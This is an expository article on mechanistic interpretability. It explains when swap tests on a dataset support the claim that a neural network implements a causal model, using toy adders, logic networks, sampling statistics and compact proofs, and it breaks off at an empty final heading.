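# Testing whether a neural network implements a causal model when only inputs from the data are checked

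## Neural networks as causal models, and what a swap tests

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Anyone who runs the network can record every number along the way, but the record explains little. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how networks work internally, look for a shorter account of the same computation that a person can follow, such as that the network adds two quantities, stores the sum, and then adds a third. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an account is true of a network. The researcher writes the account down as a small causal model, pairs its variables with parts of the network, and checks whether changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable. When it does, people in the field say that the network *implements* the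 model. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the word as informal shorthand for similar behaviour under interventions.

The full claim that a neural network implements a causal model covers every possible setting of the network's internal states, but researchers typically examine only the states it reaches on inputs from a dataset. Judging how far these tests support the full claim first requires understanding what a single test does.

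### Causal models

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables, called its parents. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, we can start with the variables that have no parents and run the model forward until every variable has a value. The same starting values always give the same result, because no mechanism involves chance.

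A circuit from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the parts of a causal model. It has four input variables, A1 to A4, each of which is 0 or 1. The variable B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 compares A3 and A4 in the same way, and the output C compares B1 and B2. When all four inputs are 0, B1 and B2 are both 1, so C is also 1.

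An intervention fixes a variable to a chosen value by replacing that variable's mechanism with a constant function and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. In the circuit, fixing B2 to 0 makes C equal 0, and changing A3 or A4 no longer has any effect because B2 no longer depends on its parents. Feeding an input to a model is also an intervention, because it fixes the input variables.

A forward pass, the run of a network from input to output, has the same form as a causal model. Each neuron's activation, the number it produces on a given input, is a variable. Its mechanism is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer followed by a fixed nonlinear function. Computation moves through the layers in one direction, so there are no loops, and the weights determine every mechanism exactly. Geiger and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a network's activations can measure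 and manipulate them with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the small-scale variables of the weather, a brain or an economy.

Researchers can choose how finely to describe a network. A large language model has too many neurons to treat one at a time, so Sutter and colleagues work with a single layer at a single position in the text. One function then maps the input to the activations at that point, and another maps those activations to the output.

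### A network that adds three digits

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced the method with a toy example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A network receives three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum. Even if its answers are always correct, we can't tell from them how it computes the sum. It might add x and y first, or y and z first, or all three in one step.

Their hypothesis is the procedure a person might follow, working from left to right. As a causal model it has two intermediate variables and an output:

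- S1 = x + y
- w = z
- S2 = S1 + w

This is the high-level model, the small causal model that the network supposedly implements. The low-level model is the network itself, with its activations as variables. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a network small enough to check by hand. Each digit enters as ten values, with a 1 in the position for that digit and 0 in the other nine. The weights make the hidden neurons H1 and H3 both equal to x + y, and the third hidden neuron, H2, equal to z. The output neuron adds H1, H2 and H3 with weights 1, 1 and 0, so H3 has no influence on the answer.

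Comparing the two models requires an alignment, which pairs each high-level variable with a part of the network's activations. A part can contain one or more neurons, but parts can't overlap, and the alignment leaves out neurons with no counterpart in the high-level model. In the adder example, the alignment pairs each input and output with its counterpart in the other model. It also pairs hidden neuron H1 with S1 and H2 with w, and leaves out H3.

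The alignment is easy to see in this example because someone chose the weights by hand. Training sets the weights in a trained network, so each candidate alignment is a guess about where the network stores and uses a quantity. The quantity may also be spread across many neurons, in which case researchers often learn a change of coordinates that gathers it into one place.

Two models can be aligned even if they are wired differently. In a typical network, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, while the high-level model may have only a few arrows. The part of the network aligned with S1 may even depend on z to some degree, as long as the rest of the network uses it as x + y.

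### One swap, with numbers

Researchers test an alignment with an interchange intervention, or swap, which uses two inputs called the base and the source. They run the model on the source and record the value of the chosen part. Then they run the model on the base, set that part to the recorded value, and let the computation continue. Some researchers call this operation activation patching when it is applied to networks.

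Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the high-level model the base gives S1 = 3 and an output of 6, and the source gives S1 = 9 and an output of 15. Fixing S1 to 9 while the model processes the base gives

4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

In general, a swap on S1 with base (x, y, z) and source (x′, y′, z′) gives the output x′ + y′ + z.

The same swap in the network replaces H1's value on the base, 3, with its value on the source, 9. H2 is also 3 on the base, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12, as predicted. The alignment of w with H2 passes its own test on these inputs, because the high-level model predicts 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 and the network outputs 3 + 6 = 9. If the researcher had guessed that S1 aligns with H3, the swap would have left the output at 6 and the guess would have failed.

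Neither input has 12 as its correct answer, so a network could give correct sums and still not output 12 when part of its state comes from the other input. A swap can therefore reveal something that ordinary accuracy cannot.

A swap always sets a value that the network produces on some actual input. Geiger, Harding and Icard identify this as what distinguishes interchange interventions from interventions in general. On digits, H1 takes only whole values from 0 to 18, so a swap between two triples of digits can never set it to 7.5 or 400, as a general intervention could.

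### Why reading information out is not enough

A more common way to look for S1 in a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a quantity from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the quantity, but not that the network uses it, because probing doesn't involve changing anything in the network and measuring the effect.

The idle neuron H3 already illustrates the problem, since a probe would read x + y from it without error. Geiger and colleagues also constructed a second adder in which a probe misleads more thoroughly. Its hidden neurons hold x + y, x + y + z and z, and its output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe finds S1 in H1 and w in H3, just as the high-level model would suggest, yet the network uses neither. Swaps with the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6) tell the two adders apart:

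| Neuron swapped | First adder: content | First adder: output | Second adder: content | Second adder: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | x + y | 12 | x + y | 6 |
| H2 | z | 9 | x + y + z | 15 |
| H3 | x + y | 6 | z | 6 |

The high-level model predicts 12 for a swap on S1 and 9 for a swap on w. The second adder produces neither number, although both networks add three digits perfectly.

A language model can contain the same trap. Sutter and colleagues imagine a copy of a model with one extra neuron that takes the value −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. Because the neuron has no outgoing weights, the copy behaves exactly like the original on every input, but a probe would find grammatical gender in the neuron.

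The gap between the information probes find and the information a network uses also appears in networks that were not built to demonstrate it. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied BERT, an early transformer language model, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed by a single word, such as "plants" in place of "flowers", and the high-level model had one intermediate variable, the relation between those two words. Probes recovered that relation at 34 of the 36 internal locations they examined, which hardly narrows down where the network uses it. In their 2021 study of a harder version of the task, Geiger and colleagues again found that probes succeeded at nearly every location they considered, while swaps showed that the information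 affected the output at only a few.

### Where the method comes from

Philosophers were asking what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation long before the question was applied to neural networks. One early answer was that there must be a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states that preserves the transitions between them. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, a series of arguments convinced many philosophers that this criterion made implementation trivial and that they needed a stricter one.

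*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a condition for when a detailed causal model and a coarse one can both describe the same system. The two must agree about the effects of interventions. Total blood cholesterol shows how a coarse model can fail. It is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, one harmful to the heart and one protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally but have opposite effects on heart disease, so a model that contains only the total cannot consistently predict the effect of raising it.

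Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, thought this condition too permissive, partly because it let the modeller choose how to translate interventions separately from how to translate states. They tightened it in stages, and the strictest version is constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable corresponds to its own separate group of low-level variables. The core requirement is that intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result upwards gives the same result as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the coarse model. In the adder, setting H1 to 9 must give the same sum as setting S1 to 9.

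Work on networks followed in 2020, when Geiger, Richardson and Potts ran about seven million swaps at one location in BERT, one for every ordered pair of examples in their dataset. They conceded that their method was "not yet formally grounded". That same year, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated individual neurons and attention heads as intermediate causes between input and output so they could trace gender bias in language models (*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*). The 2021 paper with the adder supplied the missing formal grounding by tying swaps to constructive abstraction. Researchers still use the approach. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, applies it to how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

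These works require different amounts of agreement. Beckers and Halpern's strictest definition covers interventions in general, including those that set values no input produces. For the adder, Geiger and colleagues require agreement on every pair of digit triples. *Arithmetic in the Wild* defines causal abstraction using only the pairs in a dataset. One agreeing swap is clearly not enough, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, which explains the same adder to a wider audience, calls it only "a piece of evidence".

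Even many agreeing swaps may not be enough to show that a network implements the model. Suppose that the third digit is always 3 in some dataset, and that a researcher wrongly aligns S1 with H2, the neuron in the second adder that holds the complete sum. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 3) as the source, the swap gives 12, as the high-level model predicts. Every other pair in that dataset agrees too, but a single source with a different third digit would expose the mistake. Whether one may say that the network implements the model therefore depends on which swaps are required to agree.

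## The full claim and the restricted claim

Constructive abstraction, the strictest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions, covers interventions in general, not only swaps. Stating it exactly requires a way to compare two models with different variables.

### The full claim

An alignment pairs each high-level variable with some neurons, but it doesn't specify which value of the variable a given pattern of activations represents. The abstraction map, τ (tau), specifies this. It takes a complete state of the network, with a number for every neuron, and returns a complete state of the high-level model. In a constructive abstraction, τ consists of one function for each high-level variable, and each function depends only on the neurons paired with its variable. In the three-digit adder, the function for S1 returns the value of H1 unchanged. The function for the digit x takes ten numbers, exactly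 one of which is 1, and returns the digit corresponding to that 1's position. No function depends on the idle neuron H3, so τ discards it.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the requirement in one equation. Write L for the network, H for the high-level model, x for an input, and I ← i for an intervention that fixes the neurons I to the values i. Then

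τ( L with I ← i, run on x ) = H with τ(I ← i), run on τ(x).

The left side is the result of intervening and then translating, and the right side reverses the order. The two sides must match for every input and every intervention.

In the adder, fixing H1 to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3) gives S1 = 9, w = 3 and S2 = 12 in either order.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) reworks an example from Beckers and Halpern that shows how much the equation requires. A campaign chooses which of two advertisements to run, and 99 people then vote on a petition. The detailed model has a variable for each vote and one for the total. The coarse model sorts the voters into three groups of 33 and keeps only the number of yes votes in each group. Its final variable is 1 if the petition gets more than 49 votes and 0 otherwise. Fixing one group's count at 20 in the coarse model corresponds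 to 573,166,440 interventions in the detailed model, one for each way to choose which 20 of the 33 people vote yes. The full claim requires all of these interventions to have the same effect on the result, and they do, because the total depends only on how many people vote yes.

Some low-level interventions have no high-level counterpart. Fixing one person's vote to yes rules out a count of 0 in that group but leaves every count from 1 to 33 possible, so it neither fixes the count nor leaves it free. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues derive the translation of interventions from τ. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one if τ maps the set of low-level states compatible with the first exactly onto the set of high-level states compatible with the second. If no high-level intervention meets this condition, the full claim does not apply to the low-level intervention.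 "Every intervention" therefore means every intervention that has a translation.

An intervention can also fix several variables at once. Lorenz and Tull write constructive abstraction as one equation for each set of high-level variables other than the inputs, and each equation must hold for all values of the variables in its set. The coarse voting model has six such variables (two for the advertisements, three for the groups and one for the result), so there are 64 sets. These include the empty set, whose equation only requires the two models to agree when there is no intervention.

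### The restricted claim

A neuron in a trained network can take too many values to check them all. Lorenz and Tull note that in practice researchers may only be able to verify the condition on states "which arise from the low-level model itself". They therefore define a weaker relation, *interchange abstraction*, which requires the two models to agree after every swap. This includes swaps that replace several parts of the network at once, taking each part from a different source input.

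They then show that an interchange abstraction is a constructive abstraction with one restriction. The equation stays the same, but every value given to a part of the network must be one that the part takes when the network runs on some input. The only other difference is where the high-level value comes from. In a swap, it comes from running the high-level model on the source input, whereas the full claim translates the network's value. Both methods give the same value because the models must also agree when no values are swapped, so the translated state of the network on any source input equals the state of the high-level model.

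The restriction applies to each part separately. If two parts take their values from different inputs, the restricted claim still covers the combination, even if no single input produces it.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines a closely related notion, *input-restricted abstraction*, and describes a version of it as the one machine learning practitioners typically use. The definition also allows nested swaps, in which the source run itself contains a swap. Suppose two hidden units always carry the same bit and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The later unit is 0 on every input, so an ordinary swap of that unit can only set it to 0. But swapping just one of the two hidden units can change the later unit to 1 or −1, and a nested swap can then copy that value into another run.

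The version for practitioners adds an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. Each high-level variable can then correspond to some of these coordinates instead of whole neurons. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm fits any network if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, which makes this notion trivial. Their definition, like Lorenz and Tull's, concerns the translated values of all the high-level variables, but experiments often compare only the outputs.

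Because the restricted claim asks for less than the full claim, a single failing swap refutes both, at least for the alignment under test. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this in their 2023 paper with a network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It has two hidden units:

- H1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- H2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The network answers "true" if H1 + H2 is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. The high-level model stores the first input in V1 and the second in V2, and outputs V1 AND V2. Suppose V1 is paired with H1 and V2 with H2. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, a swap on V1 makes both variables true, so the high-level model outputs "true". The same swap in the network sets H1 to 0.60 and leaves H2 at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network answers "false".

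The alignment is at fault, because the weights have rotated the two inputs by 20 degrees. An alignment map that rotates the hidden units back gives new coordinates Y1 = x1 and Y2 = x2. When V1 is paired with Y1 and V2 with Y2, every swap passes.

### Four levels of agreement

Interchange abstraction and input-restricted abstraction both range over all the inputs that a network can receive. A researcher with a dataset has only some of those inputs, and usually tests only some of the swaps that the dataset allows. That makes four levels at which a network and a high-level model might agree:

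1. All internal states. The models agree whatever values someone gives to the aligned parts of the network. This is the full claim.
2. States that any input can produce. The models agree after every swap whose base and source come from the whole input space. This is the restricted claim.
3. States that inputs from the data produce. The models agree after every swap whose base and source come from the dataset, or from the distribution behind it.
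4. A finite sample. The models agree after the particular swaps that someone ran.

Agreement at any level guarantees agreement at the levels listed after it, but not at those before it. Researchers often define a measure at one level and estimate it at another. Geiger and colleagues (2023) score an alignment by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. Their formula averages over every possible choice of base and sources. For a task about whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, they represented each object by a random vector, so no experiment could cover every choice. They built 640,000 swap examples to learn the alignment and 19,200 to test it.

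A network with two input bits, a and b, is small enough to follow through all four levels. Its hidden units h1 and h2 both copy a. The network outputs h1 XOR b if h1 and h2 are equal, and 0 if they differ. The hypothesis is that the network computes a XOR b. The high-level model copies a into an intermediate variable A and outputs A XOR b. The alignment pairs A with h1 and h2 together.

| Hidden units (h1, h2) | Output when b = 0 | Output when b = 1 | Value of A that predicts both |
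|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | none |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | none |

The hypothesis fails when all internal states are checked. If τ translates (1, 0) as A = 0, the high-level model predicts 1 when b = 1, but the network outputs 0. If τ translates it as A = 1, the high-level model predicts 1 when b = 0, but the network again outputs 0. The same is true of (0, 1), so two of the eight outputs in the table will be wrong however τ translates these two states.

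The four possible inputs set the two hidden units only to (0, 0) or (1, 1). They form 16 ordered pairs of base and source. A source whose first bit is a′ sets both hidden units to a′, and the network then outputs a′ XOR b, where b comes from the base. The high-level model predicts the same output, so all 16 swaps pass.

Now suppose that every input in the dataset has b = 0. The dataset allows four swaps, and the network outputs a′ after each of them. A XOR b, A OR b, and A alone all predict this, so all three hypotheses pass every swap. The input (1, 1) would rule out A OR b and A alone even without a swap, because the network outputs 0 on it and both predict 1.

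This dataset still covers both hidden states that inputs can produce. But its bases lack variety, so the test never checks how the network uses those states when b = 1. The sources can also lack variety. If a is always 0 but b varies, the hidden state (1, 1) never occurs. Both A OR b and A XOR b then pass, because they differ only when A is 1.

Sampling can miss the same mistake even when the whole input space is available. The formula a OR b gives a wrong prediction only when the source has a = 1 and the base has b = 1, which is true of 4 of the 16 swaps, so a few swaps chosen at random may include none of them.

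### Whether every state needs a translation

The two-bit network fails the full claim only if τ has to be total, meaning that it translates every hidden state. A partial map may leave some states untranslated. Suppose τ sends (0, 0) to 0 and (1, 1) to 1 and is undefined on the two mixed states. Setting the hidden units to (1, 0) then no longer corresponds to any intervention on A, so its odd result doesn't count against the hypothesis. All the settings that τ does translate behave as the high-level model predicts.

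Beckers and Halpern require total maps. Lorenz and Tull also use total functions, so by their definitions A XOR b is an interchange abstraction of the two-bit network but not a constructive abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues depart from Beckers and Halpern by allowing partial maps "for more flexibility".

The choice affects even standard examples such as the hand-built adder, which fails the full claim if τ must be total and S1 keeps its range of 0 to 18. An intervention can set H1 to any real value. If it sets H1 to 19 on an input with z = 0, the network outputs 19. Since 19 is a possible sum of three digits, the high-level model must output 19 too, but that would require S1 = 19, which is outside its range.

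The AND network has the same problem after its rotation. In the new coordinates it outputs "true" when 1.28·Y1 + 0.60·Y2 is greater than 1.8, so fixing Y1 to 2 makes it output "true" whatever the second input is. Setting V1 to either value cannot produce this result, because V1 AND V2 is false whenever V2 is false. Geiger and colleagues (2023) report an IIA of 100% for this network. They call the high-level model a perfect abstraction of it, which is correct only if τ may be partial.

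Some networks satisfy the full claim with a total map. If the AND network rounded Y1 and Y2 to 0 or 1 before combining them, τ could use the same rounding and would map every real number to a value that predicted its effect.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe a standard way to build a partial map for swaps. For each input, τ maps the activations in the aligned part of the network to the value that the high-level variable takes on that input. It is undefined on all other activations. If two inputs produce the same activations but different high-level values, τ cannot be defined this way and the alignment fails. This would happen in the two-bit network if the hidden units were paired with a variable that copies b. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) both set the hidden units to (0, 0), which τ would have to map to both 0 and 1.

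A map built from runs translates only the values that some input produces, so it reduces the full claim to roughly the restricted one. The case for accepting this is that there is no sensible prediction for H1 = 19 or Y1 = 2 in a model with a handful of values, and requiring one would rule out networks that everyone agrees implement the model. The case against is that researchers also alter activations directly to change a network's behaviour, and may set them to values that no input produces. A claim with a partial map doesn't guarantee what happens then. A partial map may be enough for explaining how a network handles its inputs, but predicting the effects of arbitrary changes to its activations requires τ to cover those changes.

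Partial maps also create a technical difficulty. The rule for translating an intervention covers every state compatible with it, including states the network would never reach. In the two-bit network, the input (1, 0) fixes a and b but is compatible with all four settings of the hidden units, two of which have no translation. *Causal Abstraction* treats the matching condition as false in such a case. Read literally, this leaves an ordinary forward pass without a high-level counterpart, even though both models give the same result for it. With a partial τ, the hypothesis about the two-bit network therefore holds only if untranslatable states are ignored when matching interventions.

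### When passing every swap proves the full claim

In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues prove that agreement on swaps can be enough for constructive abstraction. The proof depends on allowing τ to be partial. They apply the result to the harder of their tasks, which is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The high-level model has 18 input variables for the words of the two sentences, one intermediate variable N and one output. N might be the relation between the objects of the two sentences. The alignment pairs N with the vector of activations at one layer and one position in the text. If the swap at that location gives the predicted output for every ordered pair of examples in the dataset, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

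The proof considers only interventions that fix all the inputs, and these may also fix N or the output. They fall into a few cases:

- If an intervention fixes only the inputs, the models agree as long as the network gives the right output. A swap that uses the same example as base and source checks exactly this.
- If it also fixes N to some value n, its counterpart sets the location to a vector that τ translates as n. Since τ is defined only on vectors that some example produces, the counterpart is a swap from that example, and all such swaps have passed.
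- If it fixes the output, it does so in both models, and there is nothing left to compare there.

Without the partial map, the second case would include vectors that no example produces, and the swaps would provide no evidence about them. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that their partial maps exclude some possible interventions on the network from the proof. The two-bit network shows that this limitation is unavoidable. It passes every swap but still fails when τ must be total, so passing every swap isn't enough to prove the total version.

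The argument also requires the dataset to contain every input that the high-level model can receive, and each value of N to occur in some example. If the inputs with b = 0 count as the whole input space of the two-bit network, the result applies to A, A XOR b and A OR b alike. This is consistent, because the three models compute the same function on those inputs. The result becomes misleading only if someone applies one of the three models to inputs with b = 1.

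Another assumption is that no vector stands for two different values of N. Passing every swap doesn't guarantee this, because two examples with different values of N could produce the same vector at the location. Swaps from these examples have identical effects in the network, so they can all pass only if the two values also have identical effects on the high-level output for every base. In that case the swaps don't distinguish the two values, and merging them would repair the map.

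The restriction to one intermediate variable also matters. When Geiger and colleagues introduce the adder, they describe testing S1 and w with separate swaps, and say informally that this leaves no other interventions to test. But a researcher can also fix S1 and w together. An adder could keep a spare copy of its input and output H1 + H2 unless both hidden neurons conflict with the copy, in which case it outputs 0. Swapping H1 or H2 alone gives the predicted sum, because the other neuron still matches the copy. Taking H1 from one source and H2 from another can make both conflict with the copy, and the network then outputs 0 instead of the predicted sum.

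The original adder has no such trap, and Geiger and colleagues prove separately, directly from its weights, that it satisfies the full claim with a partial map. For a trained network with several intermediate variables, a check has to include joint swaps. Lorenz and Tull include them in their definition. In the 2023 experiments with two intermediate variables, Geiger and colleagues randomly mixed single-variable swaps with swaps that took each variable from a different source.

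## What an exhaustive check costs and what a sample buys

Joint swaps make a complete check much larger. Suppose there are N possible inputs and the high-level model has k intermediate variables. The researcher can choose the base in N ways. Each variable then has N + 1 options, because the researcher can leave it alone or give it the value it takes on any of the N sources. That makes (1 + N)^k combinations per base, one of which swaps nothing, so the total number of swaps is

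N((1 + N)^k − 1).

The three-digit adder has 1,000 inputs, so the test that Geiger and colleagues set for S1 takes a million swaps. Each swap takes one run on the base, since the researcher can run every source once beforehand and store its activations. At 10,000 runs per second, the totals for a task with 1,000 inputs would be:

| Intermediate variables | Swaps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 seconds |
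| 2 | 1,002,000,000 | 28 hours |
| 3 | 1,003,003,000,000 | 3.2 years |

The hand-built adder can be checked exhaustively with far fewer runs than there are swaps, because H1 takes only 19 different values across the 1,000 inputs, H2 takes only 10, and two sources that give the same value lead to the same run. Swapping H1 alone, H2 alone or both gives 19 + 10 + 190 = 219 different settings per base, so 219,000 runs cover all of the roughly one billion swaps. This shortcut rarely works for a trained network, because its activations usually differ slightly between any two inputs, even when the high-level variable has the same value on both. The swaps are partly a test of whether those differences matter.

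Listing every input to a language model is impossible, even for short prompts. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. That gives about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens, and about 10^94 swaps for a single variable.

These counts are for one alignment. A network with 12 layers that reads ten tokens has 120 combinations of layer and position where a variable might be, and 14,280 ways to place two variables at different locations. One failing swap is enough to reject a candidate, so most wrong candidates take few swaps to rule out, and only those that keep passing need the full check. But a variable may occupy only some of the neurons at a location. A vector of 768 activations has 2^768 subsets, and an alignment map adds infinitely many choices of coordinates.

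The full claim is even harder to check by listing cases, because it covers infinitely many values of H1 alone. Computers store activations with finite precision, but a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible patterns, so a layer of 768 such numbers has about 10^7,398 states. Algebra can sometimes cover every case at once, as in the proof from the hand-built adder's weights. When the weights are too complicated for that, researchers have to sample or look for a more elaborate proof.

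### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of all swaps would fail, and a researcher draws n swaps independently at random. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and n is 300, this is about 4.9%, so 300 passes in a row are fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, if n independent swaps all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to e^−3, or about 5%.

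If the 19,200 test swaps that Geiger and colleagues used in 2023 were independent and all passed, they would bound the failure rate at about 0.016%. Many experiments are much smaller. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 100 pairs of inputs for most settings. An earlier version used 50, and the median change in the peak effect between the two versions was only 0.010. So 100 pairs seem to be enough to estimate an average effect, but 100 passes without a failure would still allow a failure rate of 3%. The study also keeps only pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly, so its results don't cover swaps involving inputs that the model gets wrong.

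The 3/n bound assumes that the researcher chose the alignment before seeing the test swaps. Suppose each of 120 candidate locations would fail 5% of swaps, and each is tested on its own 100 random swaps. Each location has a 0.6% chance of passing all 100, but there is about an even chance that at least one location will. A researcher who picks the best-scoring location therefore needs fresh swaps to test it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports intervals that are explicitly conditional on the attention heads already selected, because the resampling doesn't repeat the selection.

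### A million pairs from a thousand inputs

A researcher with 1,000 inputs from a much larger population can run all million pairs. Even if they all pass, the failure rate could be higher than the 0.0003% bound given by the 3/n rule, because the rule assumes independent pairs and each input takes part in 1,999 of them. One unusual input could make all 1,999 of its pairs fail. If the sample happens to contain no unusual inputs, all million swaps pass, even though the population may contain some.

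Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, measured the effect of this kind of reuse. The paper is about comparing AI agents on a leaderboard, but the statistical problem is the same. In one example, each unit is independently 1 with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise, and the goal is to estimate the chance that two units match, which is 68%. With 160 units there are 12,720 pairs. A standard 95% interval that treats these pairs as independent contained the true value only 15.7% of the time. When Huang replaced them with the same number of independent pairs, the interval contained it 95.1% of the time.

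Adding units made the problem worse. With 40 units and 780 pairs, the standard interval contained the true value 30.7% of the time. The estimate's error shrinks with the number of units, but the standard formula assumes it shrinks with the number of pairs, which grows much faster. Intervals from methods that account for pairs that share a unit contained the true value 92.8% to 94.0% of the time.

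None of these methods helps much with a perfect score. Huang points out that if every pair gives the same result, all the intervals shrink to a single point. The same happens with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data. If every observed swap passed, every resampled swap also passes, so the interval contains only 100%.

A simple way to get a usable bound is to split the 1,000 inputs at random into 500 pairs that share no inputs. These pairs give independent tests, and if all million swaps passed then these 500 did too, so the failure rate is below about 0.6%. In the worst case, the other swaps can't improve this bound much. If a small share q of inputs spoils every swap they take part in, whether as base or source, the failure rate is about 2q. From 1,000 clean inputs we can conclude only that q is below about 0.3%, so the bound is again about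 0.6%. That is 2,000 times the bound we would get by treating all million swaps as independent.

None of this applies to the three-digit adder, because its 1,000 inputs are the whole population. A million passes leave no uncertainty about single swaps on S1. For another network, whose tested inputs are only a sample of the population, the same million runs can be a fairly small sample. Huang makes the same distinction between describing a fixed leaderboard, where the average over all pairs is exact, and drawing conclusions about future entries.

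Repeated runs add even less evidence than repeated inputs. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* counts each unique matched pair of inputs as one unit, however many times the network runs on it, and groups reversed versions of the same query together.

Although fresh inputs are better for finding rare inputs, pairing the same inputs in new ways is better for finding failures that depend on a rare combination of common ones. Suppose a swap fails only if the source is of one type and the base is of another, and each type makes up 1% of inputs, so that one swap in 10,000 fails. The 500 separate pairs have only about a 5% chance of including such a swap. The full set of a million almost certainly includes one, because the 1,000 inputs contain about ten of each type.

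### Rare inputs and average scores

Suppose one input in 10,000 behaves differently from the rest. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 inputs contains none of these is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. In that case, a researcher could run every pair in the sample and get a perfect score without testing any of the unusual inputs.

The researcher needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one unusual input, but doesn't have to run all 900 million pairs. 30,000 swaps are enough to use each input once as a base and once as a source. This takes far fewer runs than the million swaps on 1,000 inputs, and is much more likely to reveal the problem, as long as the unusual input fails with most partners.

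Even a correct bound on the failure rate only limits the average. With a failure rate of 0.01%, failures could be scattered across all kinds of input, or the network could depart from the high-level model every time a prompt contains some rare phrase. The IIA can be the same in both cases. The bound offers no protection against someone who finds the phrase and uses it deliberately.

An average also depends on how the researcher draws the inputs. Almost all of the 10^47 ten-token prompts are gibberish, so a million passes on prompts drawn uniformly would provide little evidence about English sentences. Even after a million passes, the failure rate could still be three in a million, which would mean more than 10^88 failures among 10^94 swaps.

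### Proofs that cover every input

On a small enough task, running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in weighted amounts. Running a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. Four numbers was the longest input for which this was practical. Testing every swap on one variable would take 16.8 million times as many runs, because each input would be paired with every possible source.

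Their shorter proofs rely on knowing how the network works. The network gives much more weight to larger numbers, then copies the numbers it has given weight to. From this, they proved that if it answers correctly on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also answer correctly on the longer combinations built from them. This reduced the work to about 2^25 operations and guaranteed at least 95.3% average accuracy. A proof that used more of the explanation needed only 2^21 operations, but the guarantee fell to 70.2%.

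The guarantees weaken because the proofs assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes its worst possible value, whereas a swap takes a value from an actual source. These worst cases add up. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues replaced several of the network's matrices with simple approximations, each with a small error. Assuming that the errors combined in the worst possible way gave a bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice, which would make this a problem for larger networks too.

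These proofs cover every input, but they guarantee only accuracy. Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs gives the best guarantee and requires no explanation of what happens inside it. A short proof with a tight bound is good evidence that the explanation captures what matters for the network's answers. It doesn't establish constructive abstraction, because accuracy doesn't involve interventions on internal states.

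Later work has extended the method to other small tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the rearrangements of four or five objects. For a substantial fraction of these networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models is that people have had to write them by hand.

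### Why a better search algorithm may not help

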